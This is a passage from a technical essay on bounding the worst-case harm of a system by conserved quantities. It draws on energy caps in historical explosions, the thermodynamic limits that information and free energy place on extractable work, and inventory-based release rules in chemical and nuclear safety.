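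Fallout from the Bravo test reached several inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 people to radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield. A later 7-megaton test in the same series also sent its cloud to 94,000 feet, and every test at Bikini that spring left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls. Even a perfect forecast of Bravo's energy would have left out two causes of the exposure. The device stood on a coral reef, whose remains fell back to earth as large radioactive particles, and high-altitude winds carried those particles towards people.

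### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

The best-known attempt to rule out a catastrophe by calculation also concerned a nuclear store. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the heat from this would ignite more air until the whole atmosphere had burned. If all the nitrogen in the atmosphere fused in pairs, it would release about 2 × 10³² joules, roughly what the Sun gives off in a week. Because that much energy was available, an inventory could not rule out the catastrophe, and the physicists had to show that a bomb could not start a self-sustaining reaction.

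Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the report compares two rates, because a fire in the air can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy by radiation. The report divides the rate of loss by the rate of gain and calls the result the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

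Hardly anyone had measured the relevant reactions, so the three physicists adopted a policy of exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that:

- two nitrogen nuclei fuse every time they collide with enough energy to overcome their repulsion, which amounts to a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres);
- every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome that was at all likely;
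- all of this energy goes into heating the surrounding nuclei;
- the air loses energy only through the X-rays that electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei.

Even then the losses always exceeded the gains, and at lower temperatures they were thousands of times larger. The safety factor fell to a minimum of 1.6 at a temperature of around 10 MeV, or 100 billion degrees.

The report also calculates an energy budget. The particles that carry most of the heat from the fusions travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape a much smaller ball of hot air before they could heat it. Heating a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take roughly 10²⁰ joules, more than a million times the total energy of the Trinity bomb, tested in July 1945. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, an essay that goes through the report step by step, puts the shortfall at about eight orders of magnitude,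 because around 99 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would not heat the air in this way.

The true margin was wider than 1.6. The essay cites later measurements suggesting that the target area for fusion probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the assumed figure. It also reports that hot electrons lose energy to existing light, which could add up to 340 per cent to the margin. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure these reactions, and the results confirmed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, made a simpler comparison. The material around an exploding bomb is much cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, so nuclear reactions in it must be rarer than in stars, which take billions of years to burn their fuel.

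Accounts differ on how certain anyone was before the Trinity test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The essay replies to an OpenAI researcher who compared the race to build AI with physicists going ahead although they thought the test might do so. It says the physicists had already settled the question. Wiescher and Langanke are more cautious, writing that Bethe's wartime estimates were reassuring but that nobody could call ignition impossible without measured reaction probabilities. LA-602 came a year after the test, so it is weak evidence of what people knew beforehand. Its last page cites an "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and leaves open the distant possibility that air could burn in some less simple way.

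That reservation points to a limit of the method. Comparing the rates covers every temperature, which is far better than testing a few cases, but it describes the air by only a few coarse variables. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that nothing else about the arrangement matters.

### Three explosions against their caps

The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, roughly four-fifths of it uranium-235. The rest was mostly uranium-238, which fast neutrons can also split, so a sound cap has to include it. Fissioning all 64 kilograms would release about 5.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, or 1,250 kilotons. The bomb released about 15 kilotons, so the cap is a little over 80 times the actual energy release. Less than a kilogram of the uranium fissioned before the explosion pushed the rest apart and stopped the chain reaction.

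The ratio is about 120 with the cap from baryon number and about 90,000 with the cap from rest mass. With the baryon-number cap, somebody who refused to rely on any barrier would therefore have given up very little for the extra safety in this case.

Chemical explosions can come much closer to their caps. On 4 August 2020 a fire in the port of Beirut set off a store of ammonium nitrate, officially recorded at about 2,750 tonnes. Ammonium nitrate releases up to 2.6 megajoules per kilogram when it breaks down, so the cap is about 7 × 10¹² joules, or 1.7 kilotons of TNT. Engineers at the University of Sheffield used videos from social media to estimate the strength of the blast at 0.5 kilotons, with an upper limit of 1.12. The cap is about 3.4 times their best estimate and 1.5 times their upper limit.

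The Beirut cap uses a figure of 2.6 megajoules, which assumes that the water produced by the reaction condenses. Reference books often give about 1.5 megajoules, which assumes that the water stays as steam. That figure would lower the cap to about 1 kiloton, below the upper limit from Sheffield. Ammonium nitrate also contains more oxygen than its own reaction uses, so mixing it thoroughly with fuel would roughly double the energy. A cap on the warehouse therefore has to include anything else in it that could burn.

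The records may also have been out of date. The FBI estimated that only about 552 tonnes exploded, and some Lebanese officials suspected that thieves had taken part of the rest over the years. If so, the cap still held because the real stock was smaller than the recorded one, but an unrecorded delivery could have made the cap too low.

Vapour clouds have much larger ratios. Flammable gas that leaks from a tank or pipe drifts and mixes with air until something ignites it. Safety engineers estimate the blast by multiplying the cloud's full combustion energy by a yield factor, the share that ends up as blast. The looseness ratio for blast is 1 divided by this factor. American rules on chemical accidents prescribe a factor of 10 per cent for worst-case calculations that use this method, giving a ratio of 10. Studies of damage after major accidents mostly find factors between 1 and 10 per cent,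 or ratios from 10 to 100.

In 1974, a pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and released about 40 tonnes of cyclohexane, a liquid similar to petrol. The resulting explosion killed 28 people. Burning all the cyclohexane would release about 1.7 × 10¹² joules, equivalent to 415 tonnes of TNT. Investigators estimated the blast at about 16 tonnes, so the available energy was about 26 times the blast energy. The American rule would have predicted 41 tonnes, about 2.6 times the investigators' estimate, which errs on the safe side.

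These ratios compare the fuel's total energy with the energy of the blast alone. Most of the remaining energy is released as fire, so the ratio is much closer to 1 for burns and heat damage to buildings. A site safety plan that covered only blast would leave out most of the energy released.

### Rate, concentration and direction

The total energy in a store does not show how fast it comes out. A kilogram of bread contains about 11 megajoules, more than two and a half times as much as a kilogram of TNT. An adult who eats 10 megajoules a day releases as much energy as 2.4 kilograms of TNT, but at an average of about 120 watts. A detonation crosses a one-kilogram block of TNT in about 14 millionths of a second, releasing energy at about 300 billion watts.

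Fast release matters partly because it keeps the energy concentrated. Released slowly, the block's 4.2 megajoules would warm the air in a sports hall by less than one degree. In a detonation, the energy is still within a volume the size of the block when the reaction finishes, and the resulting pressure can shatter concrete. The direction of motion matters too. A rifle bullet carries about 3.5 kilojoules, enough to warm a cup of tea by about three degrees if converted to heat. The bullet carries all of that energy in one direction and delivers it to an area smaller than a fingernail.

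One could add power to the coarse model as another variable, and robot designers do limit it separately. But a limit on the power going into a system does not limit the power coming out unless something also restricts how fast the store can empty. Power is not conserved, so a system can save up energy slowly and release it quickly. A solar panel that delivers at most 10 watts collects 36 kilojoules in an hour. If the device it feeds can discharge that in a thousandth of a second, the output is 36 megawatts.

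### Whether a search can close the gap

The looseness ratios from Flixborough and similar accidents come from arrangements that nobody chose for their destructiveness. An adversary, whether a person or a capable AI system, could look for a more destructive one. Dividing a cap of 415 tonnes by 26 and telling people to prepare for 16 tonnes is therefore risky.

Engineers have often narrowed such gaps when they wanted to. The Nagasaki bomb released about 21 kilotons from a design containing 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, whose complete fission would release about 120 kilotons. The cap based on its plutonium was therefore about 6 times the yield, compared with more than 80 times for the Hiroshima bomb. Part of the Nagasaki bomb's energy came from natural uranium around the core, and a cap that included all of that uranium would be above 2 megatons. A car engine burns nearly all of each charge of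 petrol in a few thousandths of a second because it first mixes the fuel with the right amount of air. A leaking tank mixes them poorly, which is a large part of why vapour clouds have such low yield factors.

The gap can also shrink by accident. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and formed a cloud over nearby roads and car parks. Methods in use at the time predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars for open ground like this, but the damage indicated 700 or more. The cloud held no more energy than anyone would have calculated, but investigators concluded that trees and undergrowth along the lanes had made the flame speed up.

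It may also be reasonable to rely on some of these gaps. Physicists and weapons laboratories have spent decades and enormous sums looking for ways to release nuclear energy, and nobody has found a way to set off a nuclear explosion in a jug of water. An adversary with a warehouse and ordinary tools faces the same physics with far fewer resources. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at Livermore, took an adversary's view of the old question about the atmosphere and asked what it would take to start a nuclear explosion that spread without limit. They found that the oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they have, together with a bomb of 20 million megatons. They concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances.

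The evidence for the two kinds of gap is very different. Confidence that water will not explode rests on a well-tested theory of why nuclei repel each other and on a deliberate search for exceptions. Yield factors for vapour clouds are estimated from past accidents, and Buncefield showed that those accidents were a poor guide to arrangements not among them. An insurer estimating the likely cost of next year's accidents can reasonably use the yield factor, but a safety proof that must hold against an adversary should use the full combustion energy, unless a separate argument shows that the adversary cannot mix the fuel with air or confine it.

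The planners of Castle Bravo sensibly used the maximum yield when people were at risk and the most probable yield when only equipment was. At a site where the maximum is intolerable, the dependable remedy is to store less. If the port of Beirut had held 275 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, the cap would have been 0.17 kilotons, about a third of the actual explosion.

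## Free energy: how much can be extracted, and by whom

A kilogram of water gives out 335 kilojoules of heat as it cools from 100 °C to 20 °C. A machine in a room at 20 °C can turn at most about 39 of those kilojoules into work, such as lifting a weight or throwing an object. This maximum is the water's free energy in that room, and it limits any harm that requires work much more tightly than the full 335 kilojoules does.

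Free energy limits the work a system can do, but it does not limit burns in the same way, because hot water can scald someone without doing any work. A designer who caps free energy to limit heat injuries also has to allow for heat pumps, because in a room at 20 °C an ideal heat pump delivers about 8 joules of heat at 60 °C for each joule of work.

### Why a fall in free energy limits work

Free energy is

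F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy, S is its entropy and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. Suppose a machine takes heat Q from the surroundings while the system's energy changes by ΔU. Energy is conserved, so the work it gives out is

W = Q − ΔU

Taking out the heat lowers the entropy of the surroundings by Q/T. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the system's own entropy has to rise by at least Q/T. Q is therefore at most TΔS, and

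W ≤ TΔS − ΔU = −ΔF

The machine can give out no more work than the system loses in free energy.

The difference between energy and free energy matters most when heat can flow in. A ten-litre diving cylinder filled with air at 200 bar holds about 500 kilojoules of thermal energy. If the air expands slowly at room temperature, it can do about 860 kilojoules of useful work, after subtracting the work of pushing back the atmosphere. The air ends up as warm as it began, so its energy hardly changes, and heat from the room supplies the work. A cap based on free energy would be that 860 kilojoules, while a cap based on energy would have to include all the heat that could flow in from the room and the air outdoors, which makes it practically unlimited.

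Free energy is not conserved. Opening the cylinder's valve wastes all of it, but free energy cannot increase unless somebody supplies work. It can therefore serve as a budget, like the weighted total in the chemical network, which could fall but never rise.

The budget depends on the surroundings, however. A kilogram of water at 20 °C has no free energy in a room at 20 °C, but next to a large block of melting ice it has about 2.9 kilojoules, enough to lift the water nearly 300 metres. A careful designer would calculate the budget for the coldest surroundings the system could reach.

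### Entropy belongs to a description

A more basic difference between free energy and energy is that free energy includes an entropy term. A single microstate has a definite energy but no entropy of this kind, because entropy measures how many microstates fit a description. Two people who describe the same box differently can therefore both calculate its free energy correctly and get different values.

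Suppose a box has 20 grams of neon-20 in one half and 22 grams of neon-22 in the other, at the same temperature and pressure. A chemist in 1900, who did not know that neon atoms come in different weights, would have thought that both halves held the same gas and that mixing them made no free energy available. Someone with two pistons, each letting through a different isotope, could in principle extract about 3.4 kilojoules, roughly the energy of a rifle bullet, as the gases mixed.

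The discovery of isotopes would have invalidated the chemist's cap on free energy, but not the cap on energy. A free-energy cap is therefore not strictly sound, because it holds only against agents whose knowledge and tools are no better than the description assumes. *Information and coherence as resources for work extraction from unknown quantum state* (Biswas, 2026) quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who wrote that the work extractable from a system depends on "how much 'subjective' information we have about its microstate".

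### Szilard's engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out what such information is worth, using an imaginary engine with a single molecule in a box. The surroundings keep the box at temperature T. The engine runs as follows:

1. The agent slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
2. The agent measures which half the molecule is in.
3. The agent attaches a weight to the partition so that moving it towards the empty half lifts the weight. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and pushes it to the end of the box, taking in heat from the surroundings as it does so.
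4. The agent removes the partition, and the box is back where it started.

A single molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of k_BT/V, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, so it does k_BT ln 2 of work as the volume doubles, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The box ends with the same free energy it started with, so the ordinary limit would allow no work. Without the measurement, an agent would have to guess which way to attach the weight and would extract no work on average.

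The second law still holds because the agent now has a one-bit record, and erasing it releases at least as much heat as the engine took in (the Landauer limit).

*Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron* (Koski, Maisi and colleagues, 2014) describes an engine of this type made from two small metal islands, cooled to about a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. An extra electron that could hop between the islands took the place of the molecule. In each cycle, a detector found which island the electron was on, and a rapid change of voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, the electron began to hop again and took in heat from the metal, which the engine converted to work.

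Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 k_BT ln 2 of work per cycle. The average was about 0.9 k_BT ln 2 for cycles in which the feedback worked. In the rest, the voltage change left the electron on the higher-energy island, and the cycle lost work. Without the measurement, the engine would have used up 1.55 k_BT ln 2 of work per cycle. Because the engine ran at a low temperature, all 2,944 cycles together produced less work than one ideal cycle would at room temperature. *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026) describes a more recent, quantum engine of this kind.

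### What a measurement is worth

The physicists Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda derived a general limit for agents who measure a system and act on the result, in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control* (2007). It can be written as

W ≤ −ΔF + k_BT I

Here W is the average work over many runs. I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement record, or how much the record reduces uncertainty about the system's state. It is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.69. In Szilard's engine, ΔF is zero and I is ln 2, so the limit is k_BT ln 2. *Information Thermodynamics* (2011) points out that the engine reaches this limit exactly. If the detector named the wrong half one time in ten, I would fall to about 0.37 nats and the maximum work to 53% of the ideal.

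The limit holds for any number of measurements, according to *Stochastic thermodynamics, fluctuation theorems, and molecular machines* (2012). *The Second Law of Thermodynamics and Quantum Feedback Control* (2009) shows that a controller can reach a bound of this kind whatever measurement it makes, so a better proof could not remove the information term. Sagawa and Ueda needed to assume, among other things, that the system starts in equilibrium and that the feedback is a reversible operation. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives related limits for measurement and feedback in general.

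A designer can get a usable cap from this by drawing the boundary around both the system and the agent. Each bit of the agent's memory can then add at most k_BT ln 2 to the extractable work, whether it starts blank or already holds a fact about the molecules, because erasing it for reuse takes at least as much work as it can provide. A terabyte of memory adds at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules at room temperature, which is negligible for a machine large enough to hurt someone.

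### Beating the limit by luck

Both limits on work concern averages, and a single run can do better. The Jarzynski equality shows how much better. If a system starts in equilibrium at temperature T and the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, then

⟨exp((W + ΔF)/k_BT)⟩ = 1

where the angle brackets stand for the average over many runs. The quantity inside them is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds some number a in at most a fraction 1/a of runs. The chance that the work beats the free-energy limit by ζ or more is therefore

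P(W ≥ −ΔF + ζ) ≤ exp(−ζ/k_BT)

The probability of exceeding the limit by k_BT or more is at most 37%, so small violations can be common. The bound falls to about one in 22,000 for an excess of 10 k_BT, and to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for 100 k_BT, which at room temperature is roughly the energy of a single photon of blue-green light. Even in 10³⁰ attempts, the chance of exceeding the limit by 100 k_BT at least once would be less than one in 20 trillion.

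The formula must be modified if the agent reacts to what it sees. *Information heat engine* (Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues, 2010) tested a modified version using a pair of plastic beads that jiggled in water on an electrical "staircase". Whenever a camera showed the beads in a chosen position, a computer switched the electric field to stop them falling back. With the fastest feedback, the beads gained 0.062 k_BT per cycle from 0.22 nats of information, 28% of the Sagawa–Ueda limit.

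With feedback, the average on the left of the Jarzynski equality can be greater than 1, but Toyabe and colleagues explain that it cannot exceed m, the number of outcomes the measurement distinguishes. The bound on the chance of beating the limit by ζ becomes m·exp(−ζ/k_BT). This is less than 1 only when ζ is greater than k_BT ln m, which is the most extra work that a measurement with m outcomes can make available on average.

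These probabilities assume that nobody chose the microstate. If someone deliberately arranged the molecules and remembers how, the system is not in equilibrium for that person. They have to count the free energy of the known arrangement, which is higher.

### Work from an isolated system

So far, the surroundings have supplied heat at a fixed temperature. For an isolated system, the corresponding limit is its ergotropy, the most work an agent can extract if it knows the system's state and can apply any reversible operation.

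In the simplest case, a quantum state is a list of probabilities for the system's energy levels. The reversible operation that extracts the most energy rearranges these probabilities among the levels. Suppose a system has levels at 0, 1 and 2 units of energy, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its average energy is 1.3 units. Swapping the probabilities of the top and bottom levels makes them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lowers the average to 0.7, so the ergotropy is 0.6. No reversible operation on this system alone can extract the remaining 0.7.

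A state with no ergotropy is called passive. For a state like the one above, this means that no energy level is more likely to be occupied than a lower one. Pusz and Woronowicz introduced the idea in 1978, and Lenard developed it further that year.

Several copies of a passive state can still yield work when an agent processes them together. For example, a system with energy levels at 0, 1 and 3 units is in a passive state if the levels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. In a pair of such systems, the chance that the first is at 0 and the second at 3 is 0.125. The chance that both are at 1 is only 0.0625, although that combination has less energy (2 units instead of 3). Swapping the two combinations yields 0.0625 units of work on average. An inspector who tested the systems one at a time would find that neither could do any work.

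A state is completely passive if it remains passive however many copies an agent combines. Pusz, Woronowicz and Lenard showed that these are exactly the thermal states. In a thermal state, the probability of a combination depends only on its total energy, so no swap releases energy. Francica (2024) explains in *Resource theories with completely passive states and passive states as free states* that, for other states, the yield per copy approaches a limit set only by the state's energy and entropy.

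The energy gap between passive and thermal states can be very large in principle. *Most energetic passive states* (Perarnau-Llobet, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2015) gives evidence that the gap is small for large systems with short-range forces, which include most ordinary matter. This evidence is more reassuring for materials in a warehouse than for a specially built quantum device.

### Work for someone who has measured only coarsely

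Ergotropy assumes the agent knows the whole state. Biswas studies observational ergotropy, the work available to an agent who knows only the results of one type of measurement. The agent treats possibilities the measurement cannot distinguish as equally likely and chooses the best operation on that basis.

Suppose the agent in the first example, with levels at 0, 1 and 2, has an instrument that lets it distinguish the bottom level from the other two but not those two from each other. The agent assigns each of those two a probability of 0.4 and can extract 0.5 units on average instead of 0.6. With no measurement, the agent could only shuffle the levels at random, which would yield 0.3. Biswas proves that blurring a measurement in this way never increases the yield, and that the best possible measurement recovers the full ergotropy.

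An inspector who measures only a system's energy can miss all of its extractable work. If a two-level quantum system is in an equal superposition of its lower and upper levels, an energy measurement finds each level half the time, just as it would for a random mixture that yields no work. But an agent who knows about the superposition can turn the system into its lower state and gain half the energy difference between the levels. Mahanti, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *All coherent measurements provide observational ergotropic advantage*, show that any measurement sensitive to such superpositions reveals more extractable work than all energy measurements for at least some states. They also note that determining the full state of a large quantum system quickly becomes impractical.

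### Work that is there but too hard to find

Even an agent with complete information may be unable to work out how to use it. *Computational Work Extraction* (Arora, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines computational ergotropy as the work that an efficient agent can extract from a system, given a description of its energy levels and a reasonable number of copies of its state. An agent is efficient if the computing and the extraction each take a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

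The first result requires no unproved assumptions. There are states of n qubits (quantum two-level systems) from which an all-powerful agent could extract nearly n units of work, while any efficient agent could extract almost none. For 300 qubits, even a process with 4 × 10²² elementary operations would extract less than 10⁻²⁷ units, out of almost 300.

In this example the total energy lies between −n and n. A state picked at random almost certainly has an average energy very close to zero, so an agent who could bring it down to −n would gain n units. But any particular sequence of operations turns a random state into another random state, which again has an energy near zero. The chance that a given sequence does noticeably better is so small that the chances for all sequences of feasible length add up to far less than 1. There must therefore be some state from which no feasible sequence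 extracts a noticeable amount of energy. The proof doesn't show how to prepare such a state, and doing so might take impossibly long.

Arora and colleagues then construct explicit examples. One uses a random oracle, an imaginary public function that returns an unrelated random string for every input. Somebody picks n random bits, looks up the 2n-bit string the function returns, and loads that string into the system. Each 1 in the second half of the string stores one unit of energy, so the average energy is n/2. Only a tiny fraction of all 2n-bit strings can occur, and an agent with unlimited computing power could map each of these to its own string ending in n zeros, which would release all the energy.

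The strings look completely random to an efficient agent, and no rearrangement of completely random strings lowers their average energy. If the agent could extract a noticeable amount of work from the strings, it could use this to distinguish them from random ones, which the proof shows is impossible. To get the same result with a real function instead of the imaginary one, Arora and colleagues have to assume that quantum computers cannot tell some pseudorandom functions from random ones. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

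Relying on this difficulty as a safety barrier would be unwise, because the model allows the agent to act only on the system itself. A real agent could read the string and flip every 1 to a 0, which releases all the energy and leaves the agent with a record of the string. If each unit of energy were 100 k_BT, the agent would gain about 50 k_BT per bit and could erase the record using less than 1 k_BT per bit.

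A small change in equipment can also remove the barrier. Arora and colleagues consider helper qubits, called catalysts, that the agent borrows and returns in their original state. Catalysts don't change the ergotropy for an unlimited agent, but they can determine whether an efficient agent extracts nearly everything or almost nothing. In their example, the first half of the system holds a random string x, and the second half holds f(g(x)), where f and g are random oracles. With enough helper qubits to hold g(x), the agent computes g(x), uses it to turn the second half into zeros, and then clears the helpers, all with three look-ups. With only 90% as many helpers, an efficient agent can extract practically nothing from a large system. This result relies on the random-oracle model.

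### Pseudoergotropy

The most important result for inspection is what Arora and colleagues call pseudoergotropy. Each system holds a 2n-bit string, made by using a secret key to scramble n random bits followed by n zeros. Each 1 in the second half of the scrambled string again stores a unit of energy. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell these systems from ones filled with 2n completely random bits, even with many samples. Someone with the key can unscramble the string to restore the zeros, extracting at least n/4 units on average. Anyone limited to reversible operations can extract nothing from the completely random systems, with or without a key.

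The proof assumes pseudorandom permutations (scrambling methods) that are secure against quantum computers, and the key holder needs helper qubits. Arora and colleagues think of the key holder as the owner of a battery that would be useless to a thief. In a safety inspection, however, an adversary could hold the key while the inspector tries to find out whether the device can do any work. If the assumption is right, the inspector could not tell a charged device from a spent one with any practical test.

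The cap from total energy still holds. An inspector who doesn't try to determine the device's state can allow one unit of energy for each of the n bits that can store it, which gives a cap of n. An agent cannot extract more than this from the device's own energy, whatever key, computer or measurement it uses. The cap is also at most four times what the key holder can extract. This cruder cap is better here because the inspector can verify everything it depends on.

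Arora and colleagues also describe a version in which all strings have the same energy and the agent can draw heat from the surroundings. The scrambled systems then contain hidden free energy of n·k_BT ln 2, and reading the bits no longer helps, because erasing the record takes as much energy as the agent gains. As with the agent's own memory, the amount is tiny at room temperature: a terabyte could hold at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules of hidden free energy.

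### A cubic metre of air

A cubic metre of air at room conditions contains about 250 kilojoules of thermal energy, five times as much as the battery of the sealed device, but its free energy relative to surroundings in the same state is zero. By the Sagawa–Ueda limit, an agent would need about 9 × 10²⁵ bits of information about the molecules to extract all 250 kilojoules, or three to four bits per molecule. Storing that much would take nearly 400 billion hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The information would also go out of date almost at once, since each molecule collides with another roughly every 0.14 nanoseconds. Erasing the drives would take at least as much work as the agent had gained.

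To exceed the free-energy limit by even one joule, the agent would need about 44 million terabytes of perfectly used information. Exceeding it by one microjoule would still take 44 terabytes. The odds of gaining that microjoule by luck, in a process that starts from equilibrium, are worse than one in a number with 100 trillion digits. For objects on a human scale, a free-energy cap is therefore about as firm as a cap on energy, provided that the description it is based on is correct.

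For a system of one or a few molecules, the same cap limits only the average work extracted. A few k_BT of work is a large amount at that scale, and Koski and colleagues exceeded the ordinary limit in most of their cycles. A designer who needs a firm limit can add 100 k_BT to the cap to allow for chance, plus k_BT ln 2 for each bit of the agent's memory. The result may be many times the system's own free energy, but it is still a tiny amount of energy.

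In a large system, the cap is much more likely to fail because of an error in the coarse description. A diving cylinder labelled as empty may hold air at 200 bar. A safety proof based on the label would put the cylinder's free energy at zero, which is 860 kilojoules too low. An adversary could exploit the error after reading the pressure gauge, without knowing anything about individual molecules.

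## Mass: inventories, catalysts and things that copy themselves

Mass is an easy budget to audit because it is never negative and chemical reactions leave it practically unchanged. A ten-litre diving cylinder full of air at 200 bar weighs over two kilograms more than an empty one, so anyone can check its label with a scale. A cap on mass works well for substances that are used up in doing harm, but badly for catalysts and worse for anything that can copy itself.

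### What is not on site

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made the case for a mass cap in the title of a 1977 lecture and a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". The 1974 Flixborough explosion prompted this work, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*. The trade magazine CEP (2012) summarises his advice as removing hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to control them.

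Engineers now call this inherently safer design. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists four strategies: minimisation, substitution, moderation and simplification. Minimisation lowers the cap directly because there is less to release. Substitution uses a less harmful substance, so the same mass does less damage. The other two mostly make an accident milder or less likely without changing the cap. AIChE gives dynamite as an early example. Alfred Nobel made it by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert carrier, which made the nitroglycerine much less likely to go off by accident without changing the energy it held per kilogram.

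A smaller stock does not always reduce the total that can leak over time. A plant that replaces a 100-tonne tank with a 10-tonne one cuts the largest sudden leak by 90 per cent. But if it refills the small tank twice a week, more than 1,000 tonnes pass through in a year, and a slow, unnoticed leak could draw on all of it.

American regulators use inventories in a similar way. Under the Risk Management Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set out in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, plants that hold more than a set amount of certain dangerous chemicals must analyse a worst-case release. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the whole content of the fullest vessel or pipe escapes in ten minutes, at ground level, into a light wind and very stable air. A full 50-tonne tank would release 5 tonnes a minute. The operator may count a passive barrier, such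 as a wall around the tank, only if it would survive the accident and still work.

This worst case is not a sound cap on what the site can release. The rule counts only one vessel. EPA says that operators need not add two vessels together even if a pipe with a closed valve connects them. A site with ten 50-tonne tanks would therefore report 50 tonnes, although a fire or a saboteur might open several. The consultancy Primatech reports that EPA has asked whether groups of small vessels stored together should count in full. The explosion in Beirut shows why this matters: the ammonium nitrate was in bags of about a tonne each, so counting the largest container would have understated the stock more than 2,000 times. (The American rule does not cover ammonium nitrate.)

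Operators may also count a tank as half full if their own procedures keep it half full. EPA explains in *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* that such procedures had a reliable record and that it wanted to encourage them. The operator still has to include anything that staff might add to the tank during an emergency. Relying on procedures is reasonable for accidents, but a safety proof about a hostile system could not assume that the system follows them. The proof would not need that assumption if the tank could physically hold only half as much.

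The same regulations, as amended in 2024, require some plants to analyse safer technologies by May 2027. EPA proposed revising the 2024 amendments in its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), partly to reduce the burden on industry. The changes were still a proposal in August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*.

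### Five factors for a radioactive release

The US Department of Energy (DOE) starts from the full inventory too, but then reduces it step by step. For an accident at a nuclear facility other than a reactor, its analysts usually estimate the harmful release as

release = MAR × DR × ARF × RF × LPF

The material at risk (MAR) is the amount of material that an accident could act on. DOE (1996) defines the damage ratio (DR) as the fraction of this material that the accident affects. The airborne release fraction (ARF) is the share of the affected material that becomes suspended in the air. The respirable fraction (RF) is the share of the airborne particles that people can breathe into their lungs. The leak path factor (LPF) is the share that gets past walls, filters and other confinement.

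Suppose a building holds 2 kilograms of radioactive powder in cans on a shelf, and the shelf collapses. The values below are invented but plausible.

| Factor | Value | Grams left after this step | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | 2,000 g | 2,000 | The records omit a can |
| Damage ratio | 0.25 | 500 | More cans burst than expected |
| Airborne release fraction | 0.002 | 1 | An explosion scatters the powder |
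| Respirable fraction | 0.3 | 0.3 | The powder is finer than the one tested |
| Leak path factor | 0.001 | 0.0003 | Someone has left a door open |

The estimate is 0.3 milligrams, nearly 7 million times less than the stock. Only the first factor is a conservation cap. Setting all the others to 1 gives a limit of 2 kilograms, which is sound as long as the inventory is right. Each of the other factors uses knowledge of how accidents happen to lower the limit, but also adds an assumption.

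The possible errors differ greatly in size. An unrecorded can might increase the release by a tenth, while an open door would multiply it by a thousand. A single accident can change more than one factor, since an earthquake strong enough to bring down the shelf may also crack the building. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.001 is valid only if 0.001 still applies in the accidents that burst the cans.

Analysts take the middle factors from DOE (1994), which compiles experiments on spills, fires and explosions. DOE states that "the only definitive bounds are ARFs and RFs of 1.0", but considers those bounds useless in practice because releases near them would need several extreme conditions to coincide. It offers "reasonable" bounds instead, and says it is largely unknown whether a given value would cover 90 per cent of cases or 99.9 per cent. It also warns against treating the data as absolute proof of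 anything. The "reasonable" bounds would not cover an adversary who could deliberately arrange the extreme conditions.

DOE's method for choosing the fractions shows how a tighter estimate can stop being an upper bound. Suppose one test made 10 per cent of a powder airborne, of which 20 per cent was respirable, and another made 0.1 per cent airborne, of which 90 per cent was respirable. Multiplying the highest value of each fraction gives 9 per cent, although neither test released more than 2 per cent of the powder in respirable form. DOE therefore generally uses the respirable fraction from the test that made the most powder airborne, which here gives 2 per cent. But a third test that made 5 per cent airborne, of which 60 per cent was respirable, would release 3 per cent in respirable form and exceed the estimate.

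The respirable fraction also applies only to harm from breathing. Particles too coarse to inhale, like much of Castle Bravo's fallout, can still irradiate people nearby, and DOE tells analysts to leave this factor out where direct radiation matters.

Even the first factor needs care, because the most dangerous material may not exist until the accident. If enough fissile material comes together, a chain reaction creates radioactive substances that were not in the inventory. In 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso in Italy overheated and released dioxin, a poison that had formed in the hot mixture. Conservation still sets a limit, because the reactor could not produce more dioxin than its chlorine allowed. To apply this limit, the designer has to budget the chlorine atoms and assume that they end up in the most harmful compound they could form.

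### Conserved but not used up

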